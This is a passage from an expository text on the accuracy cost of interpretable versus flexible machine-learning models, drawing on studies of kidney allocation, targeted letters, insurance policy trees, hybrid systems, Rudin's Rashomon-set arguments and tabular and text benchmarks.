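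The models estimate p, the probability that one of the first 100 patients on the list will accept the kidney. Keeping a kidney in sequence when none of them would accept it costs 1, because it may end up discarded. Moving a kidney out of sequence when one of them would have accepted it costs β, for the unfairness to patients higher on the list. The expected cost is therefore 1 − p for keeping a kidney in sequence and βp for moving it, and keeping it is better when

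p ≥ 1/(1 + β).

Pollack and colleagues set β at 0.5 for their main results, which puts the threshold at 2/3. A kidney with a 60 percent chance of early acceptance has an expected loss of 0.4 if it stays and 0.3 if it leaves, so it should leave. β cannot be estimated from the data, because choosing it is a judgement about fairness.

They fitted the models to 100,674 kidneys from 2016 to 2019 and from 2023 to mid-2025, and tested them on 21,574 others. The quality score in the table is the Kidney Donor Profile Index, where a higher percentage means a riskier kidney.

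| Model | Accuracy | Average cost | Cost above boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality score, fixed cut-off at 85% | 0.744 | 0.245 | 87% |
| Quality score, converted to a probability | 0.739 | 0.180 | 37% |
| Logistic regression, five features | 0.758 | 0.165 | 26% |
| Single tree | 0.788 | 0.151 | 15% |
| System of readable rules | 0.802 | 0.143 | 9% |
| Random forest | 0.801 | 0.140 | 7% |
| Boosted trees | 0.815 | 0.131 | – |

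The first two rows show that accuracy can be a poor guide to how serious a rule's errors are. The fixed cut-off is right slightly more often than the converted score, but its weighted error total is about a third higher because it keeps too many hard-to-place kidneys in sequence, and each of those errors counts double.

The readable system's accuracy is only 0.014 below that of boosted trees, but its cost is 9.1 percent higher. These figures look so different mostly because the first is an absolute difference and the second is a relative one. In relative terms, the system makes about 7 percent more errors. Its cost rises by more than that because ten of the roughly 13 extra errors per 1,000 kidneys are of the costlier kind.

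### How the kidney system passes cases on

The readable system combines a decision tree with 80 rules extracted from the random forest. Each rule, like each final group in the tree, describes a set of kidneys by a few measurements. Pollack and colleagues used another 21,573 kidneys to estimate the share of each set that had an early taker, with a 99 percent confidence interval. The tree recommends an action only if the whole interval for the kidney's group lies on one side of 2/3. The forest rules recommend one only if every rule that applies to the kidney indicates the same action.

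If the tree and the forest rules recommend the same action, or only one of them makes a recommendation, the system follows that recommendation. If they conflict or neither makes a recommendation, the system refers the kidney for individual review. In a hospital an expert would do this review, but the study used boosted trees instead.

| Source of the recommendation | Share of kidneys | Cost, readable system | Cost, boosted trees |
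|---|---|---|---|
| Tree and forest rules agree | 79.4% | 0.114 | 0.108 |
| Tree only | 7.8% | 0.287 | 0.224 |
| Forest rules only | 6.4% | 0.267 | 0.222 |
| None, or a conflict (passed on) | 6.5% | 0.202 | 0.202 |

The rules therefore settled 93.5 percent of cases. About two thirds of the extra cost came from the 14.2 percent of cases in which only the tree rules or only the forest rules made a recommendation. If the system had passed those kidneys on as well, its cost would have been 3.1 percent higher than that of boosted trees, and the rules would still have settled 79.4 percent of cases.

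A rule can be wrong for many members of a group even when the confidence interval for the group's average lies entirely on one side of the decision threshold. One group in the tree had an interval for the chance of early acceptance from 0.499 to 0.663, just below the threshold of 2/3, so the tree's rule is to move every kidney in it. Some of those kidneys probably have a chance well above 2/3, and a flexible model can identify some of them. More data would narrow the interval but wouldn't separate those kidneys from the rest of the group.

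Eighty forest rules are a lot for a readable system, but most can be dropped. With only seven, the share of cases decided by rules fell to 89.2 percent, and the extra cost fell to 7.9 percent because boosted trees decided more of the cases.

Pollack and colleagues give no confidence interval for the cost difference, but sampling error in the test set is unlikely to explain it. The standard error would be largest if the two systems never made errors on the same kidney and both kidneys from a donor always had the same result, and even then it would be about 0.0045, compared with a difference of 0.0118.

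### Why past practice is an imperfect test

These losses in accuracy are measured against what happened to past kidneys, which depended on transplant programmes' own judgement. Programmes seldom accepted kidneys early if the donor had high creatinine, a sign of acute injury, so the rules tend to send those kidneys out of sequence. Recent studies of transplanted kidneys suggest that such an injury doesn't necessarily shorten the life of the transplant. If programmes have been too cautious, matching their choices more closely doesn't improve a model's decisions. Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent compare 113 rules with the medical literature, and it proposed reversing eight, six of them because of acute kidney injury.

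The data also leave out donors whose kidneys had been moved out of sequence, so they cannot be used to tell whether moving a kidney out of sequence prevents its discard. Among 2,738 discarded kidneys with quality scores below 85 percent, boosted trees would have moved 2,079 out of sequence and the readable system 1,920. Nobody knows how many of the extra 159 would have reached a patient.

### Choosing a letter in Zurich

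A randomised trial removes the dependence on past decisions. *Optimal multi-action treatment allocation* (Ahrens, Stampi-Bombelli and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in Zurich, where the city wanted more eligible immigrants to apply for Swiss citizenship. In the first phase, the city sent 60 percent of 5,145 immigrants one of three letters, chosen at random, and sent the rest nothing. One letter simplified the procedure, another explained the language and civics requirements, and the third was a welcome from the mayor.

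Ahrens and colleagues compared a policy tree of depth three with a plug-in rule. They fitted both rules on part of the first-phase data and evaluated them on the rest, repeating this 500 times. Compared with no letter, the plug-in rule raised the share of people applying by 6.37 percentage points and the tree by 5.50. The difference of 0.87 points has a standard error of 0.24, which makes this one of the few clear measurements of how much worse a readable rule performs.

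The tree achieves 86 percent of the plug-in rule's gain, but most of that gain does not come from targeting. Sending everyone the letter about requirements would have raised applications by 4.05 points. Targeting adds another 2.32 points under the plug-in rule and 1.45 under the tree, so the tree loses 38 percent of the plug-in rule's gain from targeting.

In the second phase, the city used the tree to choose letters for half of 1,717 people who had not yet received one, and sent the other half random letters. Letters chosen by the tree raised applications by 5.1 points compared with no letter (standard error 1.6). Their advantage over the best single letter was 1.3 points (standard error 1.5), which is too uncertain to show that targeting helped. The city never used the plug-in rule, so the estimate of how much worse the simpler tree performs rests on the first-phase data alone.

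### Insurance and infant deaths in Indonesia

When the outcome is rare, even a large dataset may contain too little information for a flexible rule to use. Hatamyar and Kreif (2023), in *Policy Learning With Rare Outcomes*, asked which mothers in Indonesia should receive subsidised health insurance to reduce infant deaths. In their records of 10,622 births, 2.6 percent of the children died before their first birthday. Mothers did not receive the insurance at random, so the analysis relies on adjusting for recorded differences between them.

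Hatamyar and Kreif estimated treatment effects with four flexible methods. From each they derived a plug-in rule and two policy trees of depth two, one fitted directly to corrected scores and the other distilled from the estimated effects. They measured a rule by how much lower the death rate would be if everyone followed it than if everyone did the opposite. With a causal forest, the difference was 1.0 deaths per 100 births for the plug-in rule, 0.9 for the directly fitted tree and 1.1 for the distilled tree. The distilled tree did better than the plug-in rule with all four methods.

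This is weak evidence that using simpler rules did not worsen outcomes. The standard errors for the trees are about 0.5 deaths per 100 births, and the data are not enough to establish even that insurance reduced deaths on average.

Hatamyar and Kreif's simulations are more informative because the best possible rule is known. The table shows what share of the best rule's advantage each rule achieved when treatment effects depended on several features in complicated ways. The effect estimates come from a causal forest.

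| Outcome | Cases | Best possible tree of depth two | Distilled tree | Plug-in rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 500 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Common | 5,000 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Rare | 500 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Rare | 5,000 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

When the outcome is common, 5,000 cases are enough for the tree to do almost as well as any tree in its class can, and the plug-in rule does much better. When the outcome is rare, 5,000 cases include only 100 to 300 events. That is too few for the plug-in rule to estimate the finer differences between people, so the tree loses almost nothing by ignoring them. With much more data, the plug-in rule would presumably outperform the tree here too.

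These simulations also compare distilled trees with directly fitted trees on equal terms. With a rare outcome and 1,000 cases, a tree distilled from the best of the four methods achieved 69 percent of the possible advantage, while a directly fitted tree achieved 62 percent. The result depends on which model the tree is distilled from. With 500 cases, a tree distilled from BART achieved 8 percent, while a directly fitted tree achieved 55 percent.

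### What extra depth adds

An analyst who has chosen trees still has to decide how deep to make them. In *Enabling Decision-Making with the Modified Causal Forest*, Bodory, Mascolo and Lechner (2024) fitted policy trees of several depths to three datasets.

The first dataset came from a 2008 lottery in Oregon that gave low-income people the chance to apply for Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. About half of the 23,527 people in the data had won. The trees chose whom to cover, up to about half of the population, to raise the share of people who visited a primary care doctor within a year. That share was 51.5 percent when people were chosen at random, 52.9 percent with a tree of depth two, and 53.5 percent with a tree of depth three or four. The depth-three tree did better than the depth-two tree partly because it covered more people, 48.3 percent instead of 46.4. Coverage raised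 a person's chance of a visit by seven percentage points on average, so the extra coverage accounts for about 0.13 of the 0.60-point improvement.

The second dataset covered 5,735 seriously ill patients, and the trees determined who should have a catheter inserted into the heart. Predicted six-month survival was 70.0 percent with trees of depth two or three, compared with 68.2 percent under the doctors' actual decisions.

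Depth mattered more in the third dataset, in which a South African lender had offered 48,852 clients randomised interest rates. The trees assigned each client a low, medium or high rate. The lender's average return was 497 rand under the original offers, 652 under a tree of depth two, 701 under one of depth four, and 717 under one of depth six. The shallowest tree therefore achieved 70 percent of the deepest tree's gain over the original offers.

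All three comparisons are between trees, so they do not show what a fully flexible rule would have added. The results are also predictions from the same causal forest that supplied the scores for fitting the trees, although they are for people who were left out of the fitting.

### Predicting outcomes and predicting effects

A flexible model leads to poor decisions if it predicts the wrong thing. Many organisations know who tends to miss a deadline but not whom a reminder would help, so they send reminders to the people most likely to miss it. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) examined this practice using an experiment that randomised reminders to renew financial aid among more than 53,000 college students. It compared choosing students by their predicted chance of renewing without a reminder to choosing them by the reminder's estimated effect on them.

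Targeting the students least likely to renew was a bad policy, and the reminders helped students with intermediate chances of renewing the most. In one year of the experiment, reminding everyone raised early applications by 6.4 percentage points from a base of 37 percent. Reminding only the half chosen by the preferred rule would have achieved about three quarters of that gain, while reminding a random half would have achieved half of it.

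This pattern can arise if a reminder multiplies every student's odds of applying by the same factor, say 1.5. A student with a 50 percent chance of applying rises to 60 percent, a gain of ten points. A student with a 5 percent chance gains only 2.3 points, and one with a 95 percent chance gains 1.6. Even with a model that predicted every student's chance perfectly, the college would choose badly if it sent reminders to the students least likely to apply.

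The best group to target varies between problems. In Fernández-Loría and Provost's advertising data, the people most likely to buy were also worth targeting. Outcome records alone cannot show whether an action works best at the bottom, middle or top of the range of predictions, so some experimentation is needed.

Whether a model predicts effects or outcomes also matters among flexible methods, as catalogue mailings show. In two campaigns a year apart, a retailer would have earned substantially more by using models that predicted the effect of a catalogue than by using models that predicted customers' spending, although both kinds beat mailing everyone or nobody. A random forest that predicted spending, with the mailing as one feature among many, did poorly. Separate forests for customers who had and had not received a catalogue gave different profits, probably because the trees in a single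 forest may seldom split on the mailing and so capture little of its effect. Part of the advantage credited to flexible models in studies may therefore come from predicting effects instead of outcomes, which a simple model can also do.

### Hybrid systems

The kidney system is a hybrid, meaning it applies a readable rule where the rule is good enough and a flexible model elsewhere. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) develops hybrids in which a tree sorts cases into groups and gives each group either a prediction or an instruction to use a black box. A reader can follow the tree to see why any case went to the black box.

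The analyst sets a price λ for each case passed on. A group goes to the black box if

errors of the black box + λ × cases in the group < errors of the tree.

Suppose a group has 100 cases, of which the tree gets 20 wrong and the black box 8. If the penalty λ for using the black box is 0.10 per case, the black box's total is 8 + 10 = 18, which is below the tree's 20, so the system uses the black box for that group. At 0.15 the black box's total rises to 23, and the system uses the tree. By varying λ, the analyst can produce systems ranging from fully readable to fully opaque.

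Schwartz and colleagues compared three ways of building such trees. One searches exhaustively for the best tree, another takes the black box into account while growing the tree, and the third grows an ordinary tree and then decides which groups to pass to the black box. Across 15 datasets, the three methods' average scores were within 0.6 percentage points of each other. Requiring the tree to decide at least 75 percent of cases, rather than at least 25 percent, lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.1 points, depending on the method.

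They also prove a limit on what the ordinary tree can lose. If the black box is equally accurate everywhere and the ordinary tree is as good as any tree that decides every case itself, the converted tree's error exceeds that of the best possible hybrid by at most

r(1 − 2r),

where r is the ordinary tree's error rate before it passes anything on. The limit is 8 percentage points when r is 10 percent, and it is never more than 12.5. If the black box is much worse in some regions than in others, the guarantee weakens and may become worthless. On a dataset built to have this property, the two more elaborate methods did better than the ordinary tree.

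In another experiment, a decision tree identified 200 species of bird from 112 visible traits, such as wing colour, and passed difficult images to a neural network that worked directly from the pixels. The tree decided 57 percent of cases, and the hybrid matched the accuracy of an existing system that fed the traits into a network with about 60,000 parameters. But the tree's explanation covers only the step from traits to species, because another neural network had to detect the traits in the image.

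These hybrids and the kidney system use different tests to decide when to pass a case on. Schwartz and colleagues ask whether the black box makes enough fewer errors to justify using it. Pollack and colleagues ask whether the rules are enough to determine which action is better, regardless of how well anyone else would decide. Their test suits cases reviewed by experts whose accuracy nobody has measured. But under this test, the rules still determined the decisions for kidneys where only the tree or only the forest rules made a recommendation, and boosted trees would have reduced costs most for those kidneys.

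### Large and small gaps

The table gives the loss from using the simpler rule in each comparison.

| Decision | Simpler rule | Compared with | Loss | Standard error | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | Single tree | Boosted trees | 15% higher cost | Not given | Past acceptances |
| Kidneys | Readable rules, 6.5% passed on | Boosted trees | 9.1% higher cost | Not given | Past acceptances |
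| Zurich letters | Tree of depth three | Plug-in rule | 0.87 points, or 38% of the gain from targeting | 0.24 points | Randomised trial |
| Insurance in Indonesia | Distilled tree of depth two | Plug-in rule | None found | About 0.5 deaths per 100 births for the tree | Observational records |
| Medicaid in Oregon | Tree of depth two | Depth four | 0.63 points | Not given | Model's predictions |
| Heart catheters | Tree of depth two | Depth three | None found | Not given | Model's predictions |
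| Interest rates | Tree of depth two | Six levels | 9% lower return, or 30% of the gain | Not given | Model's predictions |

Each percentage depends on its base, as the Zurich letters show, so the percentages can't be used to rank the decisions by how much simplicity harmed them. The 7.5 percent lost by the one-sentence coupon rule is a share of total profit and well within sampling error, so it isn't comparable to the kidney figure, even though the two numbers are similar.

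The losses were larger where the best action varied in ways that a few cut-offs could not capture and the data were rich enough for a flexible model to learn that variation. The kidney study had about 100,000 training cases and a common outcome. The letters and the interest rates both involved three possible actions, so a shallow tree had to make more distinctions with the same number of groups. The catheter and insurance studies found no loss, but they had little power to detect one. The estimated effects of the catheter ranged from −12 to +8 percentage points, with an average standard error of 6, so noise may account for much of that variation.

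Losses can also be concentrated in a small part of the population. The tree and forest rules agreed on about 95 percent of kidneys with quality scores of 85 percent or more, and on a slightly smaller share of those with scores of 20 percent or less. They agreed on only 56 percent of kidneys with scores between 70 and 85 percent.

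## Whether simple models have to be less accurate

A model simple enough to read may come so close to the truth that nobody notices the difference, even if, as the argument for flexible models assumes, such models almost never match it exactly. The difference is sometimes noticeable, as kidney placement and the Zurich letters show. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that for most tables of noisy data it is too small to notice.

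### The charge that the trade-off is a myth

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The claim mainly concerns tables whose columns are meaningful on their own, such as age or number of past arrests. Rudin wrote that on such data, neural networks, boosted trees and random forests often predict no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules if the analyst has prepared the columns well.

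Rudin also criticised the evidence for the trade-off. DARPA's well-known chart of it is not based on data, and its axes have no units. A comparison can also favour flexible models if it tests a recent neural network against CART, a tree-fitting program from 1984.

Most comparisons of simple and complex models use a fixed dataset, but analysts on a real project can correct their data as they go. Rudin's team predicted fires and explosions in New York's manholes from records that included dispatchers' typed notes and cable accounts from the nineteenth century. On any fixed version of the data, the methods' performance differed by at most 1 percent. Readable models helped the team find mistakes in the records and in its own assumptions, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly.

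Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, but a list of three rules has similar error rates on records from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. This comparison is weak evidence about flexible models, however, because COMPAS is not a flexible model. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin notes that it would probably be readable if its owner published it.

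A fairer test came in 2018, when the credit-scoring company FICO asked competition entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. One team instead submitted a readable model, which predicted as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

### How noise narrows the gap

Rudin and colleagues explain these ties with what Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four people give different accounts of the same crime. Many datasets allow many different models that are almost equally accurate. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all models f in a class whose error on the training data satisfies

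error(f) ≤ lowest error in the class + θ,

where θ is a tolerance that the analyst chooses. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole class that falls in this set.

Noise can enlarge the set. Suppose a complex model would wrongly classify 2 percent of cases and a simple one 6 percent. Now let chance reverse a share ρ of the outcomes, in a way that no feature predicts. A model with error rate L is then wrong when it was wrong before and chance left the outcome alone, or when it was right and chance reversed the outcome. Its new error rate is

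(1 − ρ)L + ρ(1 − L) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)L.

If ρ is 30 percent, the error rates become 30.8 and 32.4 percent. The gap shrinks from 4 percentage points to 1.6, so with a tolerance of 2 points the simple model is now in the Rashomon set.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe how noise also pushes analysts towards simple classes:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error more variable. For an error rate L the variance per case is L(1 − L), which rises from 0.056 to 0.219 for the simple model above.
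2. Training error becomes a poorer guide to error on new cases.
3. Analysts notice this when they test on held-out data, and they move to a smaller class. On four real datasets, the tree depth that did best in such tests fell as the researchers added noise.
4. Good models make up a larger share of the smaller class. Semenova and colleagues observed this on 19 datasets and proved it for trees under certain assumptions, because extra depth adds poor trees much faster than good ones.

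For the second step they prove a bound. If the Rashomon set, defined here by true error, contains m models and σ² is the largest variance among them, then with probability 1 − δ every model in the set satisfies

true error − training error ≤ (2/3n) log(m/δ) + √( (2σ²/n) log(m/δ) ).

If there are 1,000 models and 1,000 cases, δ is 0.05, and the simple model above has the largest variance, the bound is 4.0 percentage points without the noise and 7.2 with it. With 100,000 cases, the bound with noise drops to 0.7 points. Noise therefore gives an analyst much less reason to simplify when data are plentiful, which is when the argument for flexible models is supposed to apply. The 1.6-point gap between the two models remains however many cases there are.

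### When a simple model must exist

A large Rashomon set need not contain a simple model, but in the 2025 essay on Breiman, Rudin summarises a theorem that gives two conditions under which it does. First, the set must be large enough to contain a whole ball of functions, meaning a good model together with every function within some distance δ of it. Second, every function in the complex class must have a simple one within δ of it. Each ball then contains a simple model, which is nearly as accurate as the best model because the whole ball lies in the Rashomon set. If the set contains four balls that do not overlap, it contains at least four simple models.

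The parabola from the earlier examples illustrates the conditions. The best straight line has an excess error of 0.089. The best tree with two splits, which predicts one value for X between about −0.64 and 0.64 and a higher value outside that range, has an excess error of 0.020. An analyst might count a model as good if its total error is within 5 percent of the lowest possible.

| Noise variance | Tolerance | Is the tree good enough? | Is the line good enough? |
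|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | No | No |
| 1 | 0.05 | Yes | No |
| 2 | 0.10 | Yes | Yes |

Neither model changes from row to row. More noise only makes their errors small by comparison, so both remain misspecified in every row.

Analysts can seldom check the theorem's conditions, because they would need to know how closely the simple class approximates the good complex models. Semenova and colleagues propose an indirect check, which is whether many different methods perform about equally well on a dataset without overfitting. If they do, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed. On all 52 public datasets they examined, enlarging the model class at first reduced training error with little change in the Rashomon ratio, and then reduced the ratio with little further gain in accuracy. They suggest choosing the size at the turning point between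 these two stages.

Equal accuracy across a random forest, a neural network and boosted trees is only an indirect sign that a simple model could do as well, and it can mislead. It shows that several flexible classes contain good models, but a small class of simple models may still contain none.

### Better simple models

Rudin thinks Breiman saw a trade-off because he compared flexible models with the wrong simple ones. Linear models are too restrictive: in one that uses age, risk must rise or fall steadily with age, although the risk of reoffending falls and then levels off. A generalised additive model, or GAM, removes this restriction by giving each feature its own curve:

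prediction = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p).

For yes-or-no outcomes, the sum is usually the logarithm of the odds. *GAM(e) changer or not?* (Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues, 2022) calls the curves shape functions and describes the models as fully interpretable, because a reader can plot each curve and see what that feature contributes. A GAM would fit the parabola exactly.

GAMs are still misspecified when features interact. Suppose an outcome occurs when exactly one of two conditions holds, and all four combinations are equally common. Neither condition alone helps predict the outcome, so a GAM predicts a probability of one half for everybody, while a tree of depth two makes no mistakes. Analysts can add terms for pairs of features, but 50 features form 1,225 pairs, and a model with many of them is unreadable. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models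 by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using large pretrained models to choose the pairs.

CART, the other simple method in Breiman's comparison, builds its trees one split at a time. According to Rudin, such step-by-step methods can use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy. Rudin's group instead searches for the model that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model.

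With λ = 0.01, the search adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. This kind of search problem is hard in the worst case, as Dziugaite and colleagues' example of three-clause rules showed. A scoring system that gives each of 20 features a whole number of points from −10 to 10 has about 3 × 10²⁶ possible versions. One physician spent months trying to build such a score by hand. Rounding the coefficients of a logistic regression is quick but tends to give inaccurate scores.

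Better algorithms have made many of these searches practical by ruling out large groups of models at once. Rudin's program found the best rule list for the Broward County data in under a minute, and by 2025 Rudin reported finding accurate, sparse trees within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets. So failing to find a good simple model with CART is poor evidence that none exists.

Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), reported no trade-off in his 2001 commentary on Breiman. He wrote that all his models with 27 to 36 features performed equally well on test data, and that his readable scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that this case was an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm.

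### Data without noise or meaningful columns

Rudin's argument is weakest for images and language. If a photograph contains a chair, the correct label is always "chair", so few of a simple model's errors can be attributed to noise. Readers also can't interpret the individual inputs, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate these fields.

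*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, nevertheless holds that interpretable models need not lose accuracy even on the hardest image benchmarks. This claim depends on a broader meaning of "interpretable". One network that qualifies classifies a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head of a typical clay-colored sparrow. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from. A reader can see which parts the network matched, but a deep network still computes how similar they are. The result is therefore evidence that designers can make some of a network's reasoning visible with little loss of accuracy, but not that a model small enough to read in full could recognise the bird.

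Readable models can predict less well than complex ones even when outcomes are noisy. The kidney data had meaningful columns and hard-to-predict outcomes, yet boosted trees still predicted better than the readable models.

### What a constraint costs

Dziugaite and colleagues use approximation and estimation error to explain why researchers sometimes find that interpretable models are as accurate as other models and sometimes find that they are less accurate. Requiring a model to be interpretable never lowers approximation error but may lower estimation error, so accuracy can fall, stay the same or improve, as happened in the parabola example at different sample sizes.

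Simple models do especially badly when outcomes are nearly noiseless, partly because a richer class can then have a better guarantee on estimation error. For most classes, the bound on estimation error shrinks like √(C/n), where C measures the richness of the class and n is the number of cases. If the best model in the class makes almost no errors, the bound can shrink much faster, like C/n. Take 10,000 cases, a flexible class with C = 100 that contains a near-perfect model, and a simple class with C = 10 that does not. Leaving constants aside, the bounds are 0.01 for the flexible class and 0.03 for the simple one, so the simple class has a worse guarantee on estimation error as well as a larger approximation error.

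This analysis assumes that someone decides which models are interpretable without looking at the training data. In practice, people often judge a model after seeing its results on those data, and Dziugaite and colleagues leave that case open.

For a particular dataset, an analyst can draw the trade-off as a curve showing the lowest error achievable at each level of interpretability, as Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019) do in *The Price of Interpretability*. In their toy example, a linear formula predicts a child's age from height and weight, both in standardised units. The mean squared error is 2.04 with neither feature, 0.42 with height alone, and 0.25 with both. Leaving out weight therefore raises the error by 0.17, which is small compared with the 1.62 reduction from including height.

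Counting features does not capture everything that makes a formula hard to follow. The most accurate one is

age = 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight,

which is awkward to explain because heavier children are generally older. Weight has a negative coefficient because the formula compares children of the same height. Bertsimas and colleagues imagine a reader who meets the formula one term at a time, and they add up the errors at each stage. With height's coefficient of 2.12 alone the error is 1.13, and with both terms it is 0.25, for a total of 1.38. An analyst could instead start with the best formula for height alone and then add the best correction for weight without changing the first coefficient. The errors are then 0.42 and 0.39, for a total of 0.81. By this measure the second formula is easier to follow, and its price is the extra 0.14 in final error.

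Different weights on the stages give different curves, and if the final stage gets nearly all the weight, the measure reduces to the number of terms. There is therefore no single figure for how much accuracy is lost by making a model interpretable, because the loss depends on the dataset, the class of models and the definition of readability.

### Benchmarks on tables

Comparisons across many datasets can show how often simple models are much less accurate. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an early comparison by the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often achieve over 90 percent of the predictive power of complex ones on a widely used collection of datasets.

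*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared three black-box models with four readable ones on two public-policy problems. The first was to predict which of 1,044 Portuguese students would fail their final year. The second was to predict which of about 21,600 houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide where to send inspectors. In both problems the authority could act on only a quarter of the cases, so besides overall accuracy, Bell and colleagues measured precision, the share of correct predictions among the quarter that each model ranked highest.

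| Model | Students: accuracy | Students: precision | Houses: accuracy | Houses: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Random forest | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Single tree | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

The best black box and the best readable model were within 0.01 in accuracy on both problems, but on houses they differed by 0.07 in precision. If assessors used boosted trees instead of the single tree to choose 5,400 houses to inspect, about 380 more of those houses would be expensive. Models with similar overall accuracy can therefore differ in how well they pick the cases people act on.

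Only one model shows that gap, however, since the random forest's precision was no better than the single tree's. The precision and accuracy reported for boosted trees are also hard to reconcile. About a quarter of the houses were expensive, so a model that flags the top quarter with 85 percent precision should classify about 92.5 percent of all houses correctly, rather than the reported 89 percent.

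Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, ran a much larger comparison. They tested seven kinds of GAM against seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets, tuning every method extensively, for a total of 68,500 runs. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between predictive performance and interpretability for tabular data. This is good evidence that black boxes aren't the only models that can be highly accurate, but it doesn't show that GAMs never lose accuracy, because a trade-off that is absent on some datasets may be large on others.

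The first version of Kruschel and colleagues' comparison also dates from September 2024. Researchers have since developed more powerful tabular foundation models, which train on many tables in advance and then predict outcomes in a new table from the labelled rows they receive as input. GAMs' tie with the common methods of 2024 does not show that they would tie with these models. The newer models can improve little on a good GAM if nearly all of its remaining error is noise, but they could be more accurate if they learn interactions that both GAMs and the older black boxes missed.

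### Star ratings from reviews

Text is a harder test for simple models. *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Atrey, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) predicted Amazon customers' star ratings from the words of their reviews. It used 10,000 reviews in each of four product categories, with equal numbers for each rating, so guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The table averages the results over the four categories. All the models except VADER and BERT on its own used word frequencies, with extra weight on words that are rare in other reviews.

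| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| VADER, a fixed list of words and rules | 28.4% |
| Logistic regression | 50.5% |
| Neural network | 50.8% |
| BERT, a pretrained language model | 54.6% |
| Logistic regression with BERT's prediction added | 55.4% |
| Neural network with BERT's prediction added | 50.4% |

Atrey and colleagues gave each model an interpretability score, based partly on rankings by 20 experts, and found only a weak tendency for less interpretable models to be more accurate. Logistic regression was about as accurate as the neural network, but BERT was more accurate than both in every category.

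The gap between the two ends of the table exaggerates how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. VADER was built for social media and wasn't trained on these reviews, whereas BERT had already been trained to rate product reviews. On the other hand, the logistic regression is hardly a simple model, because it has a weight for every word and rating. BERT also dates from 2018, so newer language models may well have a larger advantage. Even in this noisy problem, a model that had learned what combinations of words mean predicted better than models that treated each word as a separate column. Meaningful columns therefore matter to Rudin's argument even when the problem is noisy.

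### Equal accuracy, different decisions

A readable model that is as accurate as a black box may still give different decisions for many people. Suppose three models classify the same ten loan applicants and each is wrong about two. If no two models are wrong about the same person, all three are 80 percent accurate, but any two of them disagree about four applicants. For six of the ten, the decision depends on which model the bank chose. Researchers call this disagreement between equally accurate models predictive multiplicity. The one-sentence coupon rule and the neural network likewise earned similar profits from largely different customers.

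Semenova and colleagues measure this disagreement by the average number of cases on which models in the Rashomon set differ, treating models with identical predictions as one. They find that it tends to rise with noise. Noise, which makes an accurate simple model more likely, therefore also tends to make the choice of model more arbitrary for the people affected.

Rudin sees an advantage in this variety, because experts can choose a model that makes sense to them without giving up accuracy. They could also require that risk never falls as a risk factor rises, or that the model treat two groups alike. But the model they choose is not necessarily closer to the truth than the others. Breiman used the Rashomon effect to argue against simple models because two statisticians can each fit a readable model that passes the usual tests, yet draw different conclusions about how the world works.

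Models with similar accuracy can also lead to decisions of very different value. With a noise variance of 2, the flat line and the two-split tree both came within 5 percent of the lowest possible error on the parabola. Suppose they predict noisy measurements of the treatment effect in the earlier example, where treatment costs 0.36. Acting on the line loses the whole possible gain of 0.117 per person, while acting on the tree, which treats everyone beyond about 0.64 in either direction, loses only 0.001.

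## When conditions change or decisions alter the data

The results so far assume that a model's new cases resemble its training data. A hospital that buys a model fitted elsewhere cannot rely on this, nor can a bank whose records predate a recession. Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and later cases. In one form, covariate shift, only the mix of cases changes, as when the new hospital has older patients. In other forms, the relationship between features and outcome changes too. Decisions can also alter the data, because an organisation usually sees only the results of the actions it takes.

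### How much of a learned pattern has to carry over

Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, work out when a flexible model predicts worse than a linear one in a new setting. In their simplest case, the average outcome for features x is

ℓ(x) + g_s(x) in the old setting, and ℓ(x) + g_t(x) in the new one.

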